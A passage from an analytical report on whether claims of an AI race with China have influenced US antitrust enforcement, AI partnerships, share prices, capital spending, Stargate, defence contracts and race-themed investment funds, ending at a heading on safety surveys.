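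Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 hearing include the claim that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies, but give no reason for it. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, gave one a year later. The AI Now Institute quotes her as saying that Americans also worried about the size and power of Chinese companies, and realised that "these companies are not going to be broken up".

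Events in China soon cast doubt on Sandberg's premise. In 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power and also took action against Tencent. Some scholars think the Chinese government was mainly reasserting its control over private firms. Even so, it was evidently willing to weaken its own leading companies during a technological rivalry. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, thought governments everywhere were learning that concentrated private power can "rival that of the state".

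The premise about scale is better founded, but it is not enough to support the companies' argument. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%. If a court had split Google's chips equally between two companies, each would still have owned more than twice as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, so the real gap is smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for splitting one American company to put China ahead.

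American enforcers have asked for the sale of Instagram, WhatsApp and the Chrome browser, none of which trains a frontier model. They have not proposed dividing a company's chips. A defender of Google or Meta can fairly answer that advertising profits pay for the chips, but that argument is about profits, which a high tax would threaten just as much as a break-up would.

Rolf and Schindler (2025), in *State Platform Capitalism*, argue that governments and platform companies share an interest that goes beyond antitrust. Washington and Beijing use their largest platforms to extend their influence abroad, and the platforms get contracts, subsidies and protection from foreign regulators in return. One example is the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, which Rolf and Schindler interpret partly as protection for American platforms. They acknowledge that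 governments also curb these companies at home, but consider these conflicts secondary.

### The platform bills of 2021 and 2022

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved bills aimed at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The bills would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products, limited their acquisitions, made it easier for users to move their data, and in some cases forced companies to sell parts of their business.

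That September CCIA, a lobby group whose members included all four companies, published a paper on the bills' risks to national security. The group argued that one bill would force American companies to share data with foreign ones, and that the limits on acquisitions would not bind foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta, then made similar points in a letter to House leaders. They warned that the bills could end America's technological lead over China, and wanted the committees responsible for national security to review them first. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

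Those ties are a reason to check the officials' reasoning, but not to dismiss it. Their worry about data was specific and could be fixed by amending the bills. The Senate sponsors of the main bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, amended it to also cover TikTok and to let platforms refuse to share data with companies that posed a security risk. The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, four months after the letter, and Biden's Justice Department endorsed it in March.

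The bill died because the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, never brought it to a vote. There is little sign that it would have passed without the warning about China, though the warning probably gave some members a respectable reason to hesitate. If the warning had decided the matter, we would expect the amendments to have won over some opponents, or the remaining ones to have talked mostly about China. But several Democrats were worried that the bill would make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech and misinformation, and others came from California, where most of the affected companies are based. The companies also paid for a large advertising campaign, much of it about losing popular services such as free Amazon delivery, and an election was coming.

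### Antitrust cases that went ahead

The China argument has had less success in court. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that courts can't excuse an anticompetitive merger because it might bring other social or economic benefits. A company relying on the rivalry with China therefore has to persuade the prosecutors, or show that the rivalry bears on competition itself.

The first Trump administration sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and the Biden administration continued the case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome and its stakes in AI companies. Google argued that these remedies would hold back American innovation during a race with China.

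In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, the department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI stakes but still sought the sale of Chrome. It said that forcing Google to sell the stakes could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing field. Anthropic had also asked the department to drop the demand, because losing Google as an investor would have lowered Anthropic's value and made it harder to raise money. Google's argument may have worked, since the timing fits, but Anthropic's objection explains the change at least as well, because it applied to the AI stakes and not to Chrome.

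Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome that September. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and told Google to share some data with competitors. One of his main reasons for restraint was that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. In a separate case in April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that Google also held illegal monopolies in advertising technology.

The FTC sued Meta in 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that it no longer had a monopoly, largely because people were spending so much of their time on YouTube and the Chinese-owned TikTok. TikTok helped Meta's case simply by being a competitor. If TikTok had disappeared from American phones, as the 2024 law allowed, Meta would have faced less competition and might have had a weaker defence.

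The clearest example of security arguments reaching a court is the antitrust case against Qualcomm, which designs mobile phone chips. In 2019 a judge ordered the company to change how it licensed its patents. The Justice, Defense and Energy departments then told an appeals court that the order could damage American leadership in 5G networks, where Huawei was the main rival. The appeals court suspended the order, citing the government's concerns, and later overturned the ruling on ordinary antitrust grounds. The security argument may therefore have changed only how soon Qualcomm was free of the order.

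Prosecutors have more discretion in settlements. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper, another maker of network equipment, for $14 billion. It settled in June, shortly before the trial. Axios later reported that intelligence officials had told the department the merger would help America compete with Huawei. But Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official who lost his job in the dispute, blamed the settlement on lobbyists with political connections. Both accounts could be true, because lobbyists who want a merger approved would naturally use the best public argument for it.

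### AI partnerships and acquisitions

Biden's FTC sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose designs are used in most phone chips and many data-centre chips, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Since then the largest AI companies have mostly grown through investments, licences and hiring, which agencies find harder to challenge than acquisitions.

In January 2025 the FTC published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in return for consultation rights, a share of revenue and commitments by the labs to spend much of the money on their clouds. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it hard for the labs to change suppliers and could deprive other start-ups of computing power, but the agency didn't bring a case alongside the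 study. The British competition authority also looked into several of these partnerships and let them all stand, in some cases because it found they weren't mergers under British law.

Meta made a similar deal with Scale AI in June 2025, five months after Scale's advertisement about the "AI war". It paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired Alexandr Wang to lead its work on superintelligence. The shares were non-voting, so the deal did not trigger an automatic merger review. That December, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, Nvidia agreed to license the technology of Groq, a smaller chip designer, and hired its chief executive and much of its staff. Neither company needed to invoke China to structure its deal this way.

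The administration did use the race argument to restrain the FTC. Its AI Action Plan, whose title refers to winning the race, told the agency to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they didn't "unduly burden AI innovation", and to reconsider its past orders. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews. The best-documented result of the instruction is therefore the end of a consumer protection order against a small company, which has nothing to do with the size of the largest firms.

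At the summit where he presented the plan, Trump said he had considered breaking up Nvidia before he knew much about the company. He said advisers had told him it would be very hard because competitors were years behind, and he did not cite China as a reason. A month later his government took a stake of about 10% in the struggling chip maker Intel, partly on national security grounds. Intel is a national champion in the older sense, a firm the state supports because it might otherwise fail, and a stronger Intel would make chipmaking less concentrated.

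The market may consolidate further even without policies that encourage it. John Dinsdale of Synergy told Haranas that many of the new cloud companies will struggle to make a profit. If some of them look for buyers, the agencies will have to decide whether to let the largest firms bid. We should learn more about the argument's influence from those decisions than from the deals so far.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

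Americans had a similar scare about Japan in the 1980s. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason logically, understand speech and hold conversations. In a widely read 1983 book, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take over the computer industry, and called for a national American effort. Feigenbaum had co-founded two AI companies that stood to benefit from such an effort.

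The project was real, unlike the Chinese "Manhattan Project" that Altman reportedly described in 2017, and Japanese firms were overtaking American ones in memory chips at the time. But Japan spent roughly $400 million and missed its main goals. Its researchers built working computers with hundreds of processors, developed new logic-based programming languages and trained many engineers, but they did not produce a machine that could converse or reason as planned. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that industry had little use for the special ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

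American companies responded by pooling their research. In 1982 a group of computer and chip makers founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), headed by Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA. They feared antitrust suits, in which a winning private plaintiff can collect three times its damages. The Justice Department said it would not oppose MCC, and in 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act. The Act required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition. Ventures that registered with the government would owe only actual damages if they lost a case.

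Under the Act, companies could share the cost of research, but they gained no new freedom to merge, fix prices or divide up markets. IBM, the largest computer company, didn't join MCC. The consortium spent tens of millions of dollars a year and produced patents, some spin-off companies and Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. It had few commercial successes, and its members voted to close it in 2000.

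The government also spent money directly. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used the Japanese project to help justify its Strategic Computing programme, which cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, more than twice the Japanese budget. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote its history, conclude that it failed to reach its goal of machine intelligence. But it did advance parallel computing and pay for early self-driving vehicles.

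America's later lead in computing came mostly from microprocessors, packaged software and the internet, which neither MCC nor the Japanese project had set out to build. The precedent therefore offers little support for the idea that a foreign challenge calls for larger firms. It is also an imperfect guide to the present, because Japan's machines never came close to reaching the market, while Chinese models are already on sale and only months behind American ones.

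Washington also broke up AT&T, the country's largest telephone company, during the same scare. In 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger used the national champion argument when he asked the Justice Department to drop its case against the company, because the military relied on a single national network. The department refused, and AT&T was split into separate companies in 1984. The break-up did no visible damage to American technology. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% afterwards, mainly because of companies outside the old AT&T group.

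### The case for more competition

Khan drew on this history in *The New York Times* in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. She argued that the release showed what happens when a government shields its largest companies from competition. In her account, American firms had grown used to solving problems with more chips and more money, and a Chinese company with less of both had found a cheaper way. In a speech the year before, she had cited Boeing as a warning. The government let Boeing merge with McDonnell Douglas, its last large domestic rival, in 1997, and in Khan's view the loss of competition contributed to Boeing's later quality and safety failures.

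DeepSeek is weaker evidence than Khan suggested. American labs were already competing hard with each other in 2024, and DeepSeek had to save computing power partly because of export controls. Her argument would be more convincing if American labs had faced little competition before R1 and become more efficient after it.

Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI, which warned loudly about China, also called the consolidation of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness, as the AI Now Institute notes. Its members worried that a few companies were hiring away researchers from universities, government and start-ups, and that the cost of computing left new firms few ways to grow.

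In a study of British companies from 1973 to 1994, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) found that innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition. They measured competition by the profit margins in each industry, and innovation by companies' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They suggest that more competition pushes firms with similar technology to innovate to get ahead of each other, but gives a firm that is far behind less reason to catch up, because it would lose most of the profit to competition once it did.

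On this theory, competition should help most in markets like frontier models, where several companies are close together. It might help less in AI chips, where Nvidia's challengers need the prospect of large profits to invest at all. But patents are a poor measure of progress in AI because labs often keep their advances secret, and no one knows where today's AI markets would fall on a curve based on data from British companies in the 1970s and 1980s.

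Studies disagree about whether competition from China leads firms to patent more. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016) found that European firms facing more Chinese imports patented more and adopted more information technology. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that American manufacturers patented less when they faced more Chinese imports. Both studies concern manufactured goods, often from cheaper producers rather than technical equals, so they are limited evidence of how OpenAI will respond to another Chinese competitor like DeepSeek.

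### Fixed costs at the frontier

The best reply to Khan is that a company pays to train a model only once, however many people use it. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train. A company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. If five companies each train a similar model, they spend $50 billion in total instead of $10 billion. Otherwise, each has to train a smaller model than a single company could have afforded. If a model's ability depends mainly on the size of its training run, dividing the money among more companies would slow American progress.

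That holds only if everyone already knows what to build. When they don't, five labs trying different methods are more likely to find a good one, and the duplicated spending reduces the risk of relying on a method that fails. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, failed experiments and chip purchases, so it greatly understates what the company spent. But it suggests that a new method can sometimes save a lab much of the computing power it would otherwise need.

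An AI lab doesn't have to be very large to train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic did it by renting computing power and raising money from outside investors. But their suppliers had to be very large, and some paid for their data centres with profits from older businesses, as Google did with profits from search. High fixed costs are therefore a stronger argument for large cloud companies than for large AI labs, but they don't justify letting a cloud company use its position against the labs that depend on it.

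More labs could also increase the pressure to cut corners on safety, as some formal models of AI races predict. A government might accept a market with only a few large firms for that reason alone, but it would then want to supervise them closely, which most companies that invoke the race have resisted.

Sharing computing power would be another way to deal with the cost. After the National Security Commission's report, federal agencies designed a National AI Research Resource to give scientists across the country access to computing power and data. The AI Now Institute objected that the government planned to license the infrastructure from the same large companies instead of building its own. The director of a Stanford institute that helped conceive the project saw no need for a public system, because the commercial cloud providers were already innovating and paying to keep theirs up to date.

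## Share prices and spending

American technology companies have presented some of their biggest investment plans as a way to stay ahead of China. If talk of a race influences private investment, the effect should appear in share prices, which reflect what investors expect, or in capital spending, which managers decide. There is fairly good evidence of how investors reacted to Chinese AI models, but much less evidence of how anyone reacted to talk of a race.

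### How an event study works

To estimate how much a piece of news moved a share's price, researchers first measure how strongly the share usually follows a market index, often using data from the previous few months. This sensitivity is the share's beta, and a share with a beta of 2 tends to move 2% when the index moves 1%. They multiply the index's movement on the day of the news by beta to get the return expected without the news, then subtract that expected return from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return, and the sum of these returns over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

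Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 3.0%. If Nvidia's shares typically move twice as much as the market (a beta of 2), the market's fall explains 6 percentage points of Nvidia's, which leaves an abnormal return of −11%. Nusca (2025) put the loss in Nvidia's market value at roughly $600 billion, so about $390 billion of it would be abnormal.

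The estimated abnormal fall depends on the researcher's choices. It is 12.5% with a beta of 1.5 and 9.5% with a beta of 2.5. Nvidia is also part of the index. If it made up 8% of the Nasdaq 100, its own fall accounted for about 1.4 percentage points of the index's 3-point fall, so part of the apparent general market movement came from Nvidia itself.

The choice of dates can matter even more. Nvidia's shares rose almost 7% in the first two trading days after R1 came out, when few American investors had noticed the model and Trump had just announced the Stargate data-centre project. A researcher who looked only at those two days might conclude that R1 was good for Nvidia.

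### How investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1

*Silicon Disruption* (2025) finds a significant negative reaction to R1 among American chip shares. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) covers a broader set of American companies from 21 to 28 January 2025. In that study, the largest AI providers and the computer and electronics makers, taken as one group, had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%.

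Zhao was mainly interested in companies that might use R1, so the main sample of 3,474 companies left out AI developers and hardware makers. Zhao classed 733 companies in the sample as exposed because they had mentioned generative AI at least once in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls. The exposed companies' shares gained about 1.2% relative to the others, which Zhao estimates was worth about $200 billion to their shareholders. Because this gain was relative, an exposed company's shares could still have fallen. The effect was larger for companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which makes sense because R1 was cheap and a company could run it on its own computers.

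Trump's inauguration and the Stargate announcement fell just before and during Zhao's study period, so politics could have moved the same shares. To check, Zhao compared companies that had talked about tariffs or the presidential election with those that hadn't, and found no similar difference.

*Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (Li, 2025) examined 152 AI companies in China and found average abnormal gains of 5.9% over ten trading days and 3.6% over twenty, relative to an index of 300 large companies. Relative to a broader index of 1,000 smaller companies, the ten-day gain shrinks to 1.1% and the twenty-day result becomes a loss of 4.2%. The paper also counts each company once per day, which turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations over eleven days and makes the results look more certain than they are.

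Zhao also found that shares in Chinese companies likely to use generative AI reacted positively, and more strongly than in America. Many of these companies used R1. Of about 920 Chinese companies that answered a question from Zhao in 2025, 23% had already adopted a DeepSeek model and 32% planned to. Investors therefore had a commercial reason to buy these shares, whatever they thought about the contest with America.

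All of these studies measure a reaction to a Chinese product. Politicians and executives had been talking about a race with China for years before 27 January, but the claim that a lab could train a leading model for a few million dollars was new to many investors. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from its o1-preview model. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about how much computing power AI would need, and so about how many chips companies would buy.

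Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January because the prospect of lower spending on chips outweighed any hope that the race would increase it. Some investors may have had that hope, since American labs and the government had a reason to buy more chips if a Chinese lab was close behind, but the share price shows only the net effect.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the shares most sensitive to AI usually did better than the least sensitive around the releases of 29 major models. The fall in chip shares after R1 was therefore unusual, which supports Taboga's view that the model's low cost alarmed investors.

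### What was different about Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers a useful comparison, because it too came close to the best American models but wasn't especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of output, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga compares how prices moved around the two releases:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
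| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Index of chip makers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI lab) | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Chinese AI lab) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The biggest losers from K3 were Moonshot's Chinese competitors, whereas we would expect Chinese labs to gain and American ones to lose if investors had mainly cared about which country was ahead. Taboga thinks these competitors lost the most because they sold similar models without the cloud services, loyal customers and other products that protect a company like Google or Alibaba. Nvidia fell 4.6%, slightly less than the market's movement would predict with the same assumed beta of 2.

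These are raw price changes, and Taboga warns against treating them as effects of the two models. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip makers generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

### Capital spending since 2024

The day after Nvidia's fall, some analysts called the sell-off overdone (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*). They were right about demand for chips, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it becomes cheaper. Believers in the race could argue instead that American companies bought more chips to stay ahead of China, and revenue figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

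Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy many of those chips. Their combined capital spending rose from about $250 billion in 2024 to about $410 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year.

| Company | Plan for 2025 and date announced | Spending in third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
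|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June, 3 January | About $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion, 24 January | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Google | About $75 billion, 4 February | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | About $100 billion, 6 February | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion |

Microsoft and Meta announced their spending plans before the DeepSeek shock of 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell, so the shock can't have prompted them. Google and Amazon announced theirs the week after it. None of the four cut its spending in response to DeepSeek's R1 model, although investors had seemed to expect cuts. Data Center Dynamics reported that Meta kept its plan after the shock, and in April Meta raised it to as much as $72 billion. *Meta's capex inflation* (Oreskovic, 2025) attributes the increase partly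 to Trump's tariffs, so some of it may reflect higher prices for the same equipment.

Microsoft's announcement is the clearest case of a company presenting its spending alongside an argument about China. Brad Smith wrote that China was offering developing countries subsidised chips and help with building data centres, according to Fortune (2025). However, GeekWire pointed out that Microsoft had already reported $20 billion of capital spending for the quarter to September 2024. That is a rate of $80 billion a year, so the spending was well under way when Smith made his argument. His argument was also about winning customers in developing countries, although more than half of the money was for data centres in the United States.

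Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's investment would "extend American technology leadership", but also that AI would drive the company's main products. TheWrap's *Meta Will Spend Up to $65 Billion to Fuel AI Expansion* reported that Meta's shares rose 0.7% in early trading that day. Large companies' shares often move that much on an ordinary morning, and investors were also learning that Meta would spend at least $20 billion more than in 2024.

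Google barely mentioned China in its submission to the White House in March 2025, while Meta called open models essential to beating China. Yet Google's spending rose 114% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 80% for Meta. This is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of a race drove spending, but two companies are too few to conclude much from, especially since Google also sells computing power to others.

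### What managers tell their shareholders

Executives explain their spending to investors in quarterly earnings calls, where, as in a prospectus, they have legal reasons not to mislead. In October 2026, Amazon justified its plans by citing "enterprises wanting to run their core and AI workloads in AWS", its cloud business, which it expected to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Google said most of its spending was for technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. Meta discussed the computing power its Muse model needs and how the company would make the model profitable. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) and *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) also stressed strong demand for AI in their coverage of the October results.

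Fitzgerald counted executives' mentions of superintelligence and found none for Amazon or Google. He didn't count mentions of China, and he quotes only parts of the calls, so China may have come up in the parts he doesn't quote.

The race with China came up in Meta's earnings call on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. Zuckerberg mentioned DeepSeek and repeated Meta's case for an American open-source standard, but he used that case to defend giving models away. He said it was too early to tell what DeepSeek meant for capital spending. His main argument for building data centres was that Meta would need them to serve billions of users.

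Managers also worry about falling behind their domestic competitors. In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He was answering a question about Google's own returns, and his reasoning would apply equally if Google's only rivals were Microsoft and Amazon.

These calls suggest that managers base their decisions mainly on customer demand and domestic competition. They don't rule out an influence from the race frame, because some of the biggest cloud customers are frontier labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs pay for computing power partly with investors' money, and some of those investors may believe in a race to AGI. Amazon would see that belief only as demand for computing power. The race frame could also make a data centre more profitable by bringing faster permits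 or lighter regulation, and a manager who took this into account would not need to mention China to shareholders.

### Stargate

Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. Culverhouse's *DeepSeek releases ChatGPT-like AI model, U.S. tech stocks tumble* describes it as a private investment of up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure. The partners said they would start with $100 billion and spend the rest over four years. OpenAI promised that the project would secure American leadership in AI and help protect national security. Trump named China as a competitor and said he would use emergency powers to help the partners get electricity.

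The plans for Stargate predated its announcement. In March 2024, reporters described a $100 billion Microsoft and OpenAI project of that name, and that summer builders began work on the site in Abilene, Texas, that became Stargate's first. OpenAI needed computing power to train models and serve its users regardless of who was president. The project's political presentation may still have helped OpenAI raise money and get permits. To find out, a researcher would need to know what lenders were told about government support and whether they would have lent without it.

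On 22 January, the first full trading day after the Stargate announcement, Nvidia rose about 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 about 1.3%. Assuming a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal gain was about 1.8 percentage points. But the announcement promised enormous orders for chips, which would have been good news for Nvidia even without any mention of China. The same problem affects any event study that tries to measure the effect of race talk from a single announcement.

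The $500 billion was also a target. Musk, who was in a legal dispute with OpenAI and ran a competing lab, claimed within a day of the announcement that the partners didn't have the money. In September 2025 the partners named five more sites and said their plans had reached over $400 billion. Companies can delay or cancel data centres they have announced, so researchers who count announcements as investment may overstate how much the talk of a race has increased spending.

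### Defence contracts and public support

The link between talk of an AI race and spending is more direct in defence, because the Pentagon's job includes preparing for a war with China. An official who believes China is ahead in military AI has a good reason to buy more of it. The Pentagon's requests for AI funding more than doubled while companies such as Scale AI and Palantir were warning about China.

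In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and said that AI would help it keep a strategic advantage over America's adversaries. That September it signed an agreement with Scale worth up to $100 million. The Army's agreement with Palantir, signed in August 2025, allows it to spend up to $10 billion over ten years, but much of that isn't new business, since the agreement replaced 75 existing contracts. The Pentagon doesn't have to spend the full amount under any of these agreements.

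The contracts matter much more to some companies than to others. Governments provided 55% of Palantir's revenue in 2024. The four contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total, an amount the four largest cloud companies spent every eight or nine hours, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the race frame were the reason for every defence contract for AI, it would explain only a tiny part of the AI boom.

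The race with China probably didn't produce all of the Pentagon's spending. Armies also saw in Ukraine how useful drones and fast analysis of battlefield data could be, and Palantir's software was in use there. A researcher could separate the two influences by comparing Pentagon programmes designed for a war in the Pacific with those equally useful against Russia or terrorist groups. If the race with China is the reason for the spending, the Pacific programmes should have grown faster.

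Public support for data centres is larger but harder to attribute to the US-China race. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, has exempted their equipment from sales tax since about 2010 to attract investment and jobs. Other states copied the exemption to compete with Virginia. At the federal level, the budget law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits immediately. The deduction is worth billions of dollars to the large cloud companies, but Congress gave the same tax break to factories and farms.

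The Trump administration cited the race when it offered federal land and faster permits for data centres. This help costs the government little but can be valuable to companies, because a data centre that opens sooner starts earning revenue sooner. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing how long similar projects take on federal and private land.

### Investment funds built on the race

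Some investors have built funds around the idea of a technological contest. America's Frontier Fund, which Eric Schmidt backed, was founded to invest in technologies in which America competes with China. Andreessen Horowitz announced more than $15 billion of new funds in January 2026, and its co-founder Ben Horowitz said the firm's mission was to make sure America wins in technology. About $1.2 billion went to its "American Dynamism" team, which invests in defence, manufacturing and other companies it considers in the national interest. The rest went mostly to software and other start-ups that venture capital firms normally fund.

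The best-known example is Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner started after his 2024 essay on the race to AGI. The fund reportedly peaked at nearly $45 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Situational Awareness Stock Portfolio*. In July 2026 it almost collapsed and sold much of its public stock portfolio to Citadel, a larger investment firm. It lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026).

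The fund had therefore grown to about 5.4 times its starting value by the end of June (1.885 ÷ 0.35). An investor who had held it since January still had a large profit, but one who bought in at the end of June had lost almost two-thirds of their money.

The fund lost so much because it had borrowed heavily to buy shares in AI companies, as Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* explains. If a fund borrows $2 for every $1 of its own and buys $3 of shares, it loses 60% of its own money when the shares fall 20%. Its lenders then demand more cash or collateral (a margin call), and the fund may have to sell shares while prices are low. Aschenbrenner told investors that he would take fewer risks that could destroy the fund. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* that he was soon investing again, with a $400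 million bet.

The gains and losses do not show whether Aschenbrenner was right about China. A fund that owns chip makers and power companies profits if AI advances as quickly as he forecast, even if China never builds AGI. It is also unclear whether the race, his earlier returns or general enthusiasm for AI attracted his investors. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in persuading others that America needs more data centres.

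### How to measure the effect of race talk on investment

No published study isolates the effect of race language on private investment, although the methods for one exist. Zhao used keywords from earnings calls to sort companies, and *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market* (Chen, 2026) combined an event study with software that classifies the text of company announcements.

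A researcher could collect several hundred announcements of AI investments by listed companies and mark those that describe a contest with China. The next step would be to pair each one with a similar announcement that doesn't, ideally by the same company and for a similar amount of money. The simplest version of the analysis would estimate

abnormal return = *a* + *b* × race + *c* × surprise + error,

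where "race" is 1 for announcements with race language and 0 for the others, and "surprise" is the difference between the planned spending and what analysts had expected. The number *b* would then be the average effect of the language.

The study would need many announcements, because share prices also move for other reasons. Suppose race language adds half a percentage point to the return, and abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 points. The researcher would need about 250 announcements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The four largest cloud companies together hold only 16 earnings calls a year, so the study would have to include many smaller firms.

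Companies also choose when to talk about China. Microsoft did so just before a new administration took office, when investors may have been expecting looser regulation anyway. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning professional investors to read the same announcement with or without a paragraph about China, then asking how much they would invest. Any average difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the paragraph, though investors might behave differently with real money.

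Political events are of limited help in isolating what moves share prices. For example, Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected the idea on the same weekend in September 2026. American stock markets were closed, so by Monday morning investors were reacting to both statements at once.

Share prices show only what investors think. To find out whether the idea of a US-China race changes what companies build, researchers would need board papers and internal forecasts from before and after managers began to worry about China. If managers justified a data centre to the board entirely by expected sales, and first mentioned China in a draft of the press release, the idea of a race probably didn't influence the decision to build it.

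### The risk from AI borrowing

The four large cloud companies used to pay for their data centres mostly out of profits, but this is becoming harder. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was about $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

The largest cloud companies are borrowing to cover some of their AI spending. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The AI industry, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects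 the industry to need even more money in 2027, and thinks this demand may be raising interest rates for everyone else.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a lab that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales then depend partly on its own investment, and both companies are in trouble if the lab can't find enough paying customers. The Bank thinks problems in one part of the financial system are more likely to spread to others because such deals increasingly connect banks, funds and insurers.

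The equipment also loses value quickly. Google expects its servers to last six years, and they made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. If all four companies split their 2026 spending the same way, they would buy about $475 billion of servers and networking equipment, which would lose roughly $80 billion in value a year. If the expected profits don't arrive within those six years, the companies will still have the debt, but much of the equipment will be out of date.

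An AI company could cite the race when asking for a government rescue. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company didn't want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He said that America had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

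## Surveys and survey experiments on the trade-off between safety and beating China

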